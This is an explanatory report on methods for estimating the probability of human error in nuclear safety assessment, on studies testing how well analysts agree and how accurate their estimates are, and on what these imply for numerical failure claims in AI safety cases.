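# What tests of human error probability methods imply for numerical failure claims in AI safety cases

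## Human error probabilities and safety cases

In human reliability analysis (HRA), analysts identify how people may fail at a safety-relevant task and estimate how likely that is. The main product is the human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task on one occasion. Nuclear safety analysts have produced HEPs for decades, and researchers have checked them against other analysts' figures, recorded errors and crew performance in full-scale simulators.

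AI developers now face a similar problem. If a developer claims that an AI system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing catastrophically, what would make that number credible? The nuclear work is relevant because analysts had to estimate probabilities for behaviour they could not fully model, and other people later tested those estimates.

### What a safety case contains

A number like the developer's would normally appear in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965, and the practice later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

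Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through an example whose main claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument splits this into the claims that the system would give attackers no extra help with conventional attacks, even with its safeguards removed, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. Evidence such as capability test results then has to support each of these smaller claims. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, since it rests on the system being unable to do the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches another inability argument, in which the developer lists dangerous capabilities as "red lines" and offers evidence that the system crosses none of them.

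The argument is the part that authors most easily skip. Feakins and colleagues object that in the published template for the cyber case, the claim about new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. When the evidence is a low test score, somebody still has to explain why the test resembles what attackers would do, and why the score means that the system cannot do the task rather than that the testers failed to get it to.

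The claims in this example contain no numbers. A developer could instead make a numerical claim, for example that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage is at most some percentage, an option Barrett and colleagues discuss. Numerical claims of this kind have long been used in nuclear safety.

### Why reactors needed a number for operator error

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the probability of an accident by combining the probabilities of many failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out the steps in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Analysts choose the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They list the initiating events that could lead there, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. For each initiating event, they work out which combinations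 of further failures end in core damage. They multiply the probabilities of the failures in each combination by the frequency of the initiating event, then add up the results.

An event tree tracks the sequences. The NRC's 2013 glossary illustrates one with a parachute jump. The main chute opens or fails, then the reserve chute opens or fails, and only the path where both fail ends in a casualty. Each branch point in a reactor's event tree has a fault tree behind it, which breaks the failure of a whole system into failures of its parts.

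The course of a reactor accident depends on whether plant systems work and on what the operators do, as the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* page explains. Leaving the operators out of the model amounts to assuming that they never err, while assuming that they always fail makes the plant look far more dangerous than it is. Analysts therefore needed a probability for operator error. Under NRC guidance from 2005, analysts should enter a human failure in the model as a "basic event", as they would a broken valve. According to the NRC, the first full-scope PRA was the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975.

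Some invented figures show how much the human error probability can affect the result. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years, the crew responds wrongly 1 time in 100, and the backup system that could still save the core fails 1 time in 1,000. This sequence damages the core once in 10 million years. If another analyst puts the crew's error at 1 in 10, the estimate rises to once in a million years, even though the hardware is the same.

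### One failure event: the ruptured steam generator

In a pressurised water reactor, hot radioactive water from the core flows through tubes inside a steam generator and boils a separate supply of clean water around them. If a tube ruptures, radioactive water leaks into the clean side and can escape from there to the atmosphere. The crew must identify which steam generator has the ruptured tube and isolate it by shutting off the steam leaving it and the water feeding it.

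The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes an experiment in which fourteen licensed crews faced this emergency in a simulator at Halden, Norway. Teams of analysts used various HRA methods to estimate how likely the crews were to fail, and the researchers compared the estimates with the results. Before anyone could estimate a probability, the organisers had to define the failure event, which is a failure stated precisely enough to be given a probability. HRA reports call it a human failure event. In this experiment, a crew failed unless it entered the correct emergency procedure, closed the steam paths and stopped the feedwater within 20 minutes of the rupture. The limit was based on what trainers expected of a crew, plus a few minutes, and the researchers conceded that such limits can make the definition of failure somewhat artificial. A crew that needed 22 minutes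 had failed, although such a delay does not necessarily damage the core.

The developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 likewise means little until the developer says what counts as a catastrophic failure and whether the figure applies to a single request, a year of use or the whole life of the system.

The crews also faced a harder version, in which a major steam pipe broke at almost the same moment as the tube and the remaining instruments that would have shown radiation on the clean side stopped working. The time limit rose to 25 minutes. All fourteen crews succeeded in the simple version, but seven failed in the harder one.

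Analysts describe such differences through performance-shaping factors, which are conditions such as time pressure, training or misleading instruments that raise or lower the chance of error. The NRC researchers defined thirteen of them, some of which differ only subtly. "Adequacy of time" compares the time available with the time the task requires, while "time pressure" is the crew's own sense of being short of time, which a crew can feel even when it has enough. The hard version worsened the factor called "indications of conditions" by removing a radiation reading that one step of the emergency procedure normally uses to direct the crew to the right instructions.

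Seven failures in fourteen attempts suggest an HEP of roughly 0.5 for the hard version. The simple version is much less informative, because crews with a true HEP of 1 in 100 would usually succeed fourteen times in a row, and so would crews with an HEP of 1 in 10,000. Even crews that failed 1 time in 10 would have no failures in fourteen attempts about 23% of the time. PRAs often need low probabilities, which the analyst therefore has to estimate from the task and the performance-shaping factors, using rules that differ between HRA methods.

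### The probability of failure and confidence in the claim

Suppose an analyst estimates that, in the simple version, the crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at the next rupture. That figure doesn't measure the chance that the estimate is wrong. Confidence in a claim is the degree of belief that the claim is true, which is separate from the failure probability the claim states.

Barrett and colleagues compare the situation to weather forecasting. If past records show that a forecaster's predictions of sun are wrong 1 time in 20, the resulting 95% measures how far to trust the forecaster. It would apply equally to a forecast that was itself a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call a probability within the claim "internal" and an assessor's belief in the claim "external".

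The two quantities do combine when someone has to decide whether to run the system, and the result can be harsh. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, took an expert who believes, with confidence 1 − *x*, that a system's probability of failure on each demand is below *y*. They asked for the worst case compatible with that belief. If the claim is true, the failure probability could be as high as *y*. If it is false, the system could be certain to fail. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

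(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With 95% confidence in the developer's claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, *x* is 0.05 and *y* is 0.0001, so the formula gives a bound of just over 0.05, or about 1 in 20. Almost all of that bound comes from the 5% doubt about the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues calculated that an expert could support an overall figure of 1 in 1,000 by arguing for the stricter claim of 1 in 10,000, but would need 99.91% confidence in it. By the same arithmetic, an overall figure of 1 in 10,000 requires 99.991% confidence in a claim of 1 in 100,000. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that real experts would ever express confidence much beyond this level, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

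The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that failure is certain if the expert is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder assumption, that the expert is wrong by no more than a factor of 100, and warn that it is harder to defend. On that assumption, 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 gives an overall chance of failure of about 1 in 1,700, which is far lower than 1 in 20 but still six times the claimed figure. Anyone who uses this assumption has to justify the factor of 100, so the size of analysts' errors matters a great deal.

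Real assessors show a similar pattern. The same researchers asked twelve experts to judge a safety function in a nuclear system. Three doubted it so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 demand in 100. Their judgements still implied an average failure probability of 1 in 100, because the small probability they gave to much worse values raised the average.

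Doubts about the parts of an argument also add up. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised this way of combining confidence, no longer recommend it for general use. It produces very low confidence in the top-level claim of any large argument, and it doesn't raise confidence in a claim when several independent lines of evidence support it.

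Some safety engineers prefer to leave such numbers out because they think the numbers give a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious concerns about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold while managers relied on risk figures that understated the uncertainty. Verbal estimates have also caused confusion. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers disagreed about what it meant for the plan to have a "fair chance".

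### Agreement and accuracy

If a second analyst arrives at the same estimate, say 1 in 1,000, confidence in it may grow, but the estimate is accurate only if it is close to how often the error happens. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, distinguished agreement from accuracy when it assessed human reliability assessment (HRA) methods in *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015). It used "reliability" for whether a method gives consistent results, and "empirical validity" for whether its numbers correlate with other data on human error.

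Estimators can agree closely and all be wrong, most obviously when they rely on the same model. In another of the Halden experiment's emergencies, the steam generators lost their water supply, and crews had to start an alternative form of cooling before the generators ran dry. Some crews missed that deadline, and the HRA teams had to estimate how likely those crews were to also fail to act before the core was damaged. Most teams used versions of one standard model, in which a first failure makes a second more likely. The NRC researchers found the resulting probabilities too pessimistic, because every crew that missed the first deadline started the cooling in time to protect the core. Another team using the same model would have added to the agreement without providing any new information about the crews.

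Disagreement between analysts is more informative than agreement. If one analyst gives 1 in 100 for an event and another gives 1 in 10,000, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more. A study that only compares analysts with one another can therefore show that a method is inaccurate, but showing that it is accurate requires a record of what people did.

### Why compare AI systems with reactor crews

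Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail because they understand how pumps wear out and because power plants run enough similar pumps to count the breakdowns. They have neither basis for estimating how often a control-room crew will make errors, and in this respect an AI system is more like the crew than the pump.

Context strongly affects how both human operators and AI models behave. The same crews that isolated the steam generator in all fourteen trials of the simple version of the emergency failed half the time in the other version. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) stress that safety belongs to a system in its environment, and that the makers of a general-purpose AI model often do not know what that environment will be. Engineers also have no complete physical model from which to calculate the behaviour of either people or AI models. They usually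 show that a conventional system meets its specification by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider seldom feasible for behaviour that a system has learned. The failures that matter most may also be too rare to show up in a modest number of trials, such as the fourteen of the simple version.

A reactor operator's error rate cannot serve as an estimate of an AI system's, because operators hold licences, train for known emergencies and follow written procedures at one plant, whereas members of the public bring many kinds of requests to an AI system. Stress also has no obvious counterpart in software, and developers can test a model far more often than anyone can put a crew through a simulator. The nuclear studies are more useful as evidence about the analysts, who had to read a description of a situation, decide which conditions mattered and give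 a number. People writing an AI safety case have to do much the same for situations that the test results don't cover.

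## How the methods calculate a human error probability

To calculate most human error probabilities, an analyst looks up the value for an ordinary version of the task in a table, then adjusts it for the conditions the crew would face. The methods differ in how finely the analyst divides the task, which conditions count, and where the numbers in the table came from. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a literature search for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Bell and Holroyd (2009) found 72 tools and acronyms and judged 17 of them potentially useful for hazardous industries. The seven methods below cover the main approaches.

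### Adding up the steps: THERP and ASEP

The oldest method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain of Sandia National Laboratories presented in 1962. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) describes how Swain's group spent the 1960s collecting data on human performance, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. Swain later adapted the technique for reactors, and the final handbook appeared in 1983.

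A THERP analyst reads the procedures, interviews operators and watches them work, then splits the task into small steps. For each step, the analyst takes a nominal error probability from the handbook's tables. The analyst raises or lowers it for performance-shaping factors such as stress, adjusts it again where one failure makes the next more likely, and reduces it if someone would probably notice the mistake in time. The analyst then arranges the steps in an event tree and adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure to get the HEP. Bell and Holroyd note that simply adding the error probabilities of the steps gives nearly the same answer if each is 0.01 or less.

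Suppose isolating the ruptured steam generator takes four steps in a written procedure. One THERP value for the probability of following a written step incorrectly is 0.001. The analyst doubles it because the crew is busy, so the probability of an error is 0.002 per step and 0.008 for all four. If a colleague would catch half of these errors, the final probability is 0.004.

The crew also has to work out what is wrong. THERP analysts use a time-reliability curve for this, which gives the chance that a crew still hasn't diagnosed the problem after a given time. In one of the handbook's tables, that chance is 0.1 after 20 minutes, 0.01 after 30 minutes and 0.001 after an hour. With 30 minutes for diagnosis, the HEP in the example is 0.014. With 20 minutes, it is 0.104, about seven times as high, and the detailed work on the four steps hardly affects the result.

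According to the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006), only a few of the handbook's values have some basis in empirical evidence, and Swain and his co-author probably had to adapt those to fit nuclear plants. The rest are their expert judgement, formed over decades of studying industrial and military work. Their data came largely from the 1960s and mostly from outside the nuclear industry. The NRC also warned that people without the right training can take values straight from the tables without doing the task analysis, which it did not consider a valid use of THERP.

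A full THERP analysis takes a lot of work, so in 1987 Swain published a shorter version, the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program (ASEP) procedure. The analyst estimates how long the crew has for diagnosis, reads a probability off a curve based on THERP's, and adjusts it for a few factors. The analyst then adds a value for carrying out the response, which depends on how complex the task is and how stressed the operators are. Swain set the values high so that errors in the estimate would tend to overstate the risk. The NRC was not convinced that this always works, because a condition that ASEP leaves out could be the main reason a crew fails.

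### Time curves and decision trees

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, sponsored a method that draws the time-reliability curve from simulator measurements. Its name, HCR/ORE, stands for Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiments. The method's developers assumed that crews' response times follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve on which a few crews take much longer than the rest. The analyst needs the median response time, *m*, and a measure of the spread, *σ*. If the crew has time *T* to respond, the probability that it fails to do so is

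1 − Φ(ln(*T*/*m*)/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As in ASEP, the analyst then adds a probability of error in carrying out the response.

If a crew has 20 minutes to respond and the median response time is 10 minutes with a spread of 0.4, the formula gives an error probability of about 0.04. Reducing the median to 7 minutes lowers the estimate almost tenfold, to about 0.004.

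Ideally, the median and the spread come from simulator runs at the plant being assessed. Analysts who can't arrange enough runs may ask operators for estimates or borrow figures from EPRI's experiments on similar scenarios. A dozen runs can give a reasonable median, but an analyst estimating a probability as low as 0.004 has to rely on the assumed shape of the curve. EPRI has not published the simulator data behind that assumption, so outsiders cannot check it.

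EPRI's Cause-Based Decision Tree (CBDT) method, which appeared in the same report as HCR/ORE, starts from possible reasons why a crew would be late, which a curve of response times doesn't give. It has eight decision trees, each for one way of going wrong, such as skipping a step in the procedure. For each tree, the analyst answers questions about the situation, and the answers lead to a probability. The analyst reduces the eight probabilities if the crew would have time to correct itself, then adds them together with a value for errors in carrying out the response.

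CBDT's developers used errors from the simulator experiments to decide which causes to include, but they adapted the probabilities from THERP. An analyst who switches from THERP to CBDT therefore still depends on Swain's numbers, although the questions are different. CBDT also has no guidance for emergencies in which the crew is short of time, the kind HCR/ORE was built for.

### Asking what could mislead the crew: ATHEANA

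Analysts using the NRC's own method, A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), look for circumstances in which a trained crew would be likely to go wrong. The method has no table of probabilities. The analysts start from the accident as the PRA describes it and search for variations that would make it harder to handle. For a tube rupture, one might resemble the hard version of the Halden scenario, with its broken steam pipe and missing radiation readings. For each variation, they consider how the crew could fail to notice the problem, misunderstand it, choose the wrong response or carry out the right one badly. They also look for errors of commission, in which the crew does something harmful, such as switching off a pump it needs.

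A facilitator then leads people who know the plant, usually operators and trainers, through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. These participants estimate the HEP directly.

The NRC considered ATHEANA among the most thorough methods for identifying what could influence a crew. It also found that the experts' numbers may be hard to trace to their source, that searching for variations takes a lot of time, and that few people had experience with the method. It left open whether teams using ATHEANA would disagree with each other more than teams using other methods, since all the methods involve some subjective judgement. The NRC has since developed a newer method called IDHEAS. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) describes it.

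### Multiplying a base value: HEART

Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985 as a quicker method that any industry could use. The analyst picks the closest match to the task from nine generic task types, each with a nominal error probability. The analyst then goes through 38 "error-producing conditions", which are HEART's performance-shaping factors, each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity with the task can make an error up to 17 times more likely, time pressure up to 11 times and boredom up to about 1.4 times.

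Conditions are seldom as bad as they could be, so the analyst also judges what proportion of each one applies. With a nominal probability *G*, maximum multipliers *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on, and proportions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the formula is

HEP = *G* × [(*M*₁ − 1)*p*₁ + 1] × [(*M*₂ − 1)*p*₂ + 1] × …

If the nominal probability is 0.003 and the analyst judges that unfamiliarity applies at 25% of its full strength and time pressure at 40%, each bracket equals 5 and the HEP is 0.075. An analyst who judged that both conditions applied in full would get 0.56 for the same task type.

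HEART's multipliers come from published experiments, though some had little evidence behind them. Williams and a colleague later reviewed them. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) reports that they went through about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They looked at how the results for each condition clustered and estimated the worst case. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, including some for which they found no new evidence. The multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures rose from 1.2 to 3. The one for having more people on a team than the task needs rose from 1.03 to 1.2, based on a single new study in which people taking a driving test were 1.29 times as likely to fail when an extra person was present.

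This is still more published evidence than most of the other methods have for their multipliers, but it does not help the analyst decide whether 40% or 100% of the time pressure applies.

### SPAR-H, and two analysts who disagree

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H), which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, is simpler still. It starts with a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is applied to the base probability. If the event involves both diagnosis and action, the analyst calculates a probability for each and adds them.

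In this invented example, two analysts, A and B, use SPAR-H to estimate the chance that a crew misdiagnoses the same emergency. Both rate five of the eight factors as normal, but they disagree on the other three. The multipliers come from the 2005 SPAR-H manual.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Base value for diagnosis | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Complexity | moderate (×2) | high (×5) |
| Stress | high (×2) | extreme (×5) |
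| Interface | normal (×1) | poor (×10) |
| Combined multiplier | 4 | 250 |
| Estimated HEP | 0.04 | 0.72 |

For A, the calculation is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The same calculation for B would give 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors make performance worse, the manual therefore has analysts use a correction. With base value *b* and combined multiplier *m*,

HEP = *bm* / (*b*(*m* − 1) + 1).

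For B this is 2.5/3.49, or about 0.72. B's estimate is eighteen times A's for the same crew in the same emergency. The gap would be larger without the correction, because B's combined multiplier is more than sixty times A's.

*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces these numbers to their sources. The base value of 0.01 for diagnosis is THERP's figure for diagnosis within 30 minutes. The base value for action matches several entries in THERP and an estimate in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study for operating a switch by mistake. Moderate complexity doubles the HEP because THERP's probability of a wrong response doubles when a crew faces four alarms at once instead of three. The multiplier of 5 for high complexity corresponds to six alarms. The tenfold multiplier for a poor interface comes from THERP's figures for valves with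 clear and ambiguous labels. Choosing the right valve is an action, but B applied the multiplier to diagnosis, as the method allows.

Where THERP had nothing suitable, the developers used other methods or their own judgement. In the 1995 version, they multiplied the HEP by 10 for poor teamwork, which they judged about as harmful as poor training or a lack of procedures. Later versions have a broader factor called "work processes", whose worst rating multiplies the HEP by 2 for diagnosis and by 5 for action.

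The 1999 revision also split the 1995 method's single factor for complexity, stress and workload into separate factors for available time, stress and complexity. The single factor's highest multiplier was 5, unless the crew had too little time to respond at all. An analyst who rates an emergency as both highly complex and extremely stressful now multiplies the HEP by 25. If the crew is stressed because the emergency is complex, that analyst may be counting much the same difficulty twice. The NRC pointed out that SPAR-H's documentation discusses such interactions in detail, but the calculation treats the factors as independent.

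### Where judgement enters

A and B disagreed only about ratings. They had already agreed on several other matters that could have changed the result just as much.

Someone first had to define the failure event, which is usually the job of the team building the PRA. Under SPAR-H, barely adequate time for diagnosis multiplies the HEP by 10 and extra time multiplies it by 0.1. A and B both rated the time as normal. If the definition had allowed the crew longer, they might both have rated it as extra, which would have lowered A's estimate to 0.004.

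They also had to decide what the task consists of, and both thought that the crew needed to diagnose something. An analyst who believed that the crew only had to follow its procedures would start from 0.001 instead of 0.01. Two teams using ASEP took that view of the tube ruptures in the Halden study, according to *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Liao, Bone and colleagues, 2012), which found the guidance on when to include diagnosis insufficient. Breaking down the task takes more work in THERP, and the NRC identified differences in how finely analysts split up tasks as a source of disagreement. Boring notes that HRA has no agreed standard for the right level of detail.

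The analyst next chooses which row of a table fits the task. THERP gives 0.001 for short procedures and 0.003 for procedures of more than ten steps. In HEART, the analyst has to match the task to one of the nine types. With SPAR-H, A and B avoid most of this work because its developers already chose the THERP rows when they decided, for instance, that high complexity is like six simultaneous alarms. The result still depends on that judgement, but every user of SPAR-H shares it and few would think to question it.

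The next step is to rate the factors. A and B may have had the same facts about the emergency and still disagreed about whether to rate its complexity "moderate" or "high". HCR/ORE has no such ratings, but its users face a similar problem when they ask operators how long a response would take.

Finally, an analyst can give credit for recovery, the chance that someone notices the error and corrects it before it does harm. Suppose A expected a later alarm to prompt the crew to correct nine out of ten misdiagnoses, while B expected nobody to notice. A's estimate would fall from 0.04 to 0.004, while B's would stay the same, at about 180 times A's.

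### Why analysts still use these methods

If A and B had guessed 0.04 and 0.72, a reviewer could do little more than pick one or take an average. With the SPAR-H ratings written down, the reviewer can see that the interface is the largest source of disagreement and inspect the control panel. If B then agreed that the interface was normal, B's estimate would fall to 0.25. The rest of the gap would come from complexity and stress, which the two analysts could argue about separately.

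Liao and colleagues also counted traceability among ASEP's strengths, because a reader can generally follow how the analyst estimated the time and how much each factor contributed. They cautioned that if an analyst shifts a rating to allow for something the method doesn't cover, and doesn't record the reason, nobody can reconstruct the judgement afterwards. EPRI sells software that stores the inputs and results automatically, but an analyst still has to write down why a rating is "high".

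The work can be useful even if the final number is poor. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, the THERP handbook, is also meant to help users recognise equipment, procedures and working practices that make errors likely, so that the plant can improve them. The NRC said that a PRA can misrepresent the plant's risk if analysts leave out an important operator action, however accurate the individual HEPs are, and that a careful study of what operators have to do is the best chance of finding the omission.

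Boring and Blackman wrote that SPAR-H, which Blackman helped to develop, "does not guarantee valid HEP estimates". They recommended checking its results against the plant's history, other analyses and the opinion of people who know the work.

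## Early tests of agreement and accuracy

Early tests of HRA methods either compared several analysts' estimates for the same failure event or compared estimates with recorded error rates. Suitable records exist mainly for fairly common errors. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues reviewed both kinds of study in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (2008) to help design the Halden experiment.

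### The Ispra exercise

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, asked fifteen teams to analyse the same tasks at a German pressurised water reactor. The teams came from eleven countries and represented industry, utilities, regulators and research institutes (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). One of the two cases was a routine test of the system that feeds water to the steam generators, which staff carry out following written procedures. The teams had to estimate how likely staff were to cause a fault during the test or leave one undetected.

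The organisers ran this case in three phases, leaving the teams fewer decisions in each. In the first phase, each team used its own approach but worked from the same materials, which included the procedures, descriptions of the control panels, a video of staff doing the tasks, and answers to other teams' questions. The teams divided up the work so differently, and concentrated on such different parts of it, that the organisers could hardly compare the results.

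For the next phase, the organisers settled the assumptions and picked two failure events: failing to notice that a check valve had failed, and leaving venting valves open after the test. They also told the teams to use THERP and the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM). In SLIM, judges weight the performance-shaping factors and rate the task on each, which gives an index of how likely success is. The analyst needs some tasks with known HEPs to convert this index into a probability.

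The estimates were still far apart. Poucet, who wrote the final report, attributed this to differences in how the teams interpreted the event, how finely they divided it and which actions they thought necessary. The teams also differed over recovery and dependence, meaning how one failure changes the probability of another.

In the last phase, the organisers supplied the whole analysis of one failure event and asked the teams only for its probability. The estimates varied less than before but still differed considerably. Some teams looked up the same step in different THERP tables, and teams that used the same table often chose different rows. Choosing THERP's value for long procedures instead of short ones is enough to triple an estimate, and an analyst may make several such choices for one event.

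Boring and colleagues report that the estimates in many cases differed by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), even after the organisers had removed the differences in modelling. Much of this was analyst-to-analyst variability, the spread of estimates for one failure event when different people or teams use the same method. THERP had the least. The estimates also showed method-to-method variability, the spread when different methods are used. THERP and SLIM generally gave similar results, but some teams had used THERP values to convert their SLIM indexes into probabilities, so the two methods were bound to agree to some extent.

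The other case required diagnosis. The plant loses its outside power supply, the reactor shuts down, and the crew has 40 minutes to work out what to do before the water in the steam generators falls to a critical level. The organisers let the teams model this as they liked. Many used the Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model, the forerunner of HCR/ORE, and their results varied more than those of teams using THERP. Time curves may be part of the reason, because they fall so steeply that a modest disagreement about the time available can produce a large difference in the HEP.

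More detailed work didn't necessarily help. The teams that broke the tasks into the smallest steps tended to miss the most important errors, and some of their details had no basis in the documents.

Nobody recorded how often real staff made these errors, so the exercise cannot show which team came closest. Boring and colleagues also point out that the organisers made every team use SLIM without documenting how much experience each team had with it. So inexperience could account for some of the spread.

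In *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events*, Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) attribute much of the disagreement at Ispra to a more basic problem, loosely specified failure events, and note that it took three rounds to get the teams analysing the same thing. They think the problem persists thirty years later. A PRA defines a failure event by its effect on the plant, so the analyst has to decide which tasks the event includes, and newer methods such as SPAR-H give less guidance on this than THERP did. They also suspect that the Halden organisers defined their events more carefully than analysts usually do in practice. If so, an analyst at a working plant is closer to the situation in the first round at Ispra, when the teams were not yet analysing the same thing, than to that in the last.

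### The same problem with pipes and tanks

Assessments of equipment failure can vary widely too. The Joint Research Centre also asked eleven teams to assess the risk from an ammonia storage plant, where a broken pipe or tank could release a toxic cloud. Most teams searched the process systematically for failures that could matter, while four considered every plausible break that could cause a release. Boring and colleagues report that the results were quite different, even among teams that had taken the same approach. Failure frequencies from fault trees differed considerably from those that other teams took from historical records.

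A later exercise on a similar plant measured the disagreement. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams analysed a site with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002), Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared the teams' frequency estimates for eleven accidents. Only six teams gave estimates, because the seventh used a method that doesn't produce frequencies. The coordinators then specified several assumptions and had the teams recalculate. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents.

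| Accident | Original estimates | After fixing assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams had considered lengths from 10 to 900 metres for the 10-inch pipe. One had assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, and others that it was always in use. When all the teams assessed 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, their disagreement almost disappeared. For seven of the eleven accidents, the teams' final estimates were within a factor of about 50 of each other.

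The truck's unloading arm was different because one team included causes that the others did not, such as the truck moving by accident or someone connecting the arm badly. That team had no data on these causes, so it guessed, and the guesses made up most of its estimate. Without that team, the range would have been about 40. The range for the truck's tank widened because another team's recalculated estimate was more than 600 times its original one.

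Lauridsen and colleagues found that some teams had taken different numbers from the same data source, much as the Ispra teams had with THERP's tables. The six teams agreed much better on how the accidents ranked. In their original estimates, nearly all ranked the same accidents as most likely, and all ranked the one involving the truck's tank as least likely.

The disagreement would have mattered to anyone planning houses nearby. One Dutch rule for existing plants uses the area where a person there all year would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by an accident. One team calculated an average radius of 125 metres for that area, and another calculated 1,310 metres. These distances also reflect disagreements about how ammonia escapes and spreads. At the stricter level of 1 in a million, the distances ranged only from 820 to 1,676 metres.

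The exercise may have exaggerated how much analysts normally disagree. The teams could visit the plant only once and had to send all their questions through the coordinators. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues say in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that misunderstandings about the plant may therefore have had an unusually large influence. The Ispra teams also depended on documents and relayed answers, so the same could be true of them.

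Boring and colleagues also point out that the organisers of the Ispra exercise compared single numbers, and that if each team had given a range, the ranges might have overlapped. Experience with equipment reliability makes this doubtful. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, summarises four exercises that the Joint Research Centre ran on parts of PRA, including one on the reliability of plant systems. Lauridsen and colleagues recall that in an early exercise on this subject, each team's own error range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' single estimates. Those teams were too sure of their numbers, and the Ispra teams' ranges might have been too narrow as well.

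### Kirwan's thirty tasks

Kirwan's 1997 validation study is the best early evidence that HEPs can be accurate. Kirwan took 30 tasks from CORE-DATA, a database of human errors. The error rates for 29 of them came from observations in working plants or simulators, and the rate for the other came from expert judgement. Thirty analysts estimated the HEPs, ten with each of three methods that the British nuclear industry used widely: THERP, HEART and Justification of Human Error Data Information (JHEDI). Kirwan first checked that the analysts had proper experience with their method, then gave them descriptions of the tasks and two days to finish.

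According to Boring and colleagues, an average of 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate, and no analyst had fewer than 60% within that range. Estimates from 23 of the 30 analysts (about 77%) correlated significantly with the recorded rates. JHEDI gave the most pessimistic results, followed by HEART and then THERP.

The 72% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because an estimate within a factor of ten can be anywhere from a tenth of the true rate to ten times it. Two analysts can both meet that standard and still differ by a factor of 100. Meeting it also takes little skill. Someone who wrote 0.01 for every task would be within a factor of ten whenever the true rate was between 0.001 and 0.1.

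The correlations are better evidence of skill, because a person who gives the same answer every time can't produce one. With 30 tasks, however, a correlation of about 0.36 passes the usual significance test but accounts for only about 13% of the variation. Most of the analysts could tell error-prone tasks from safer ones to some extent, which is useful for deciding what to fix first, but this doesn't show that their individual numbers were good enough to use in a PRA.

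Boring and colleagues describe the analysts' consistency as generally strong, with some exceptions. HEART users chose different generic task types for the same task, and THERP and JHEDI users divided the tasks differently. THERP users also struggled to be consistent about diagnosis and about tasks that involved the human-machine interface.

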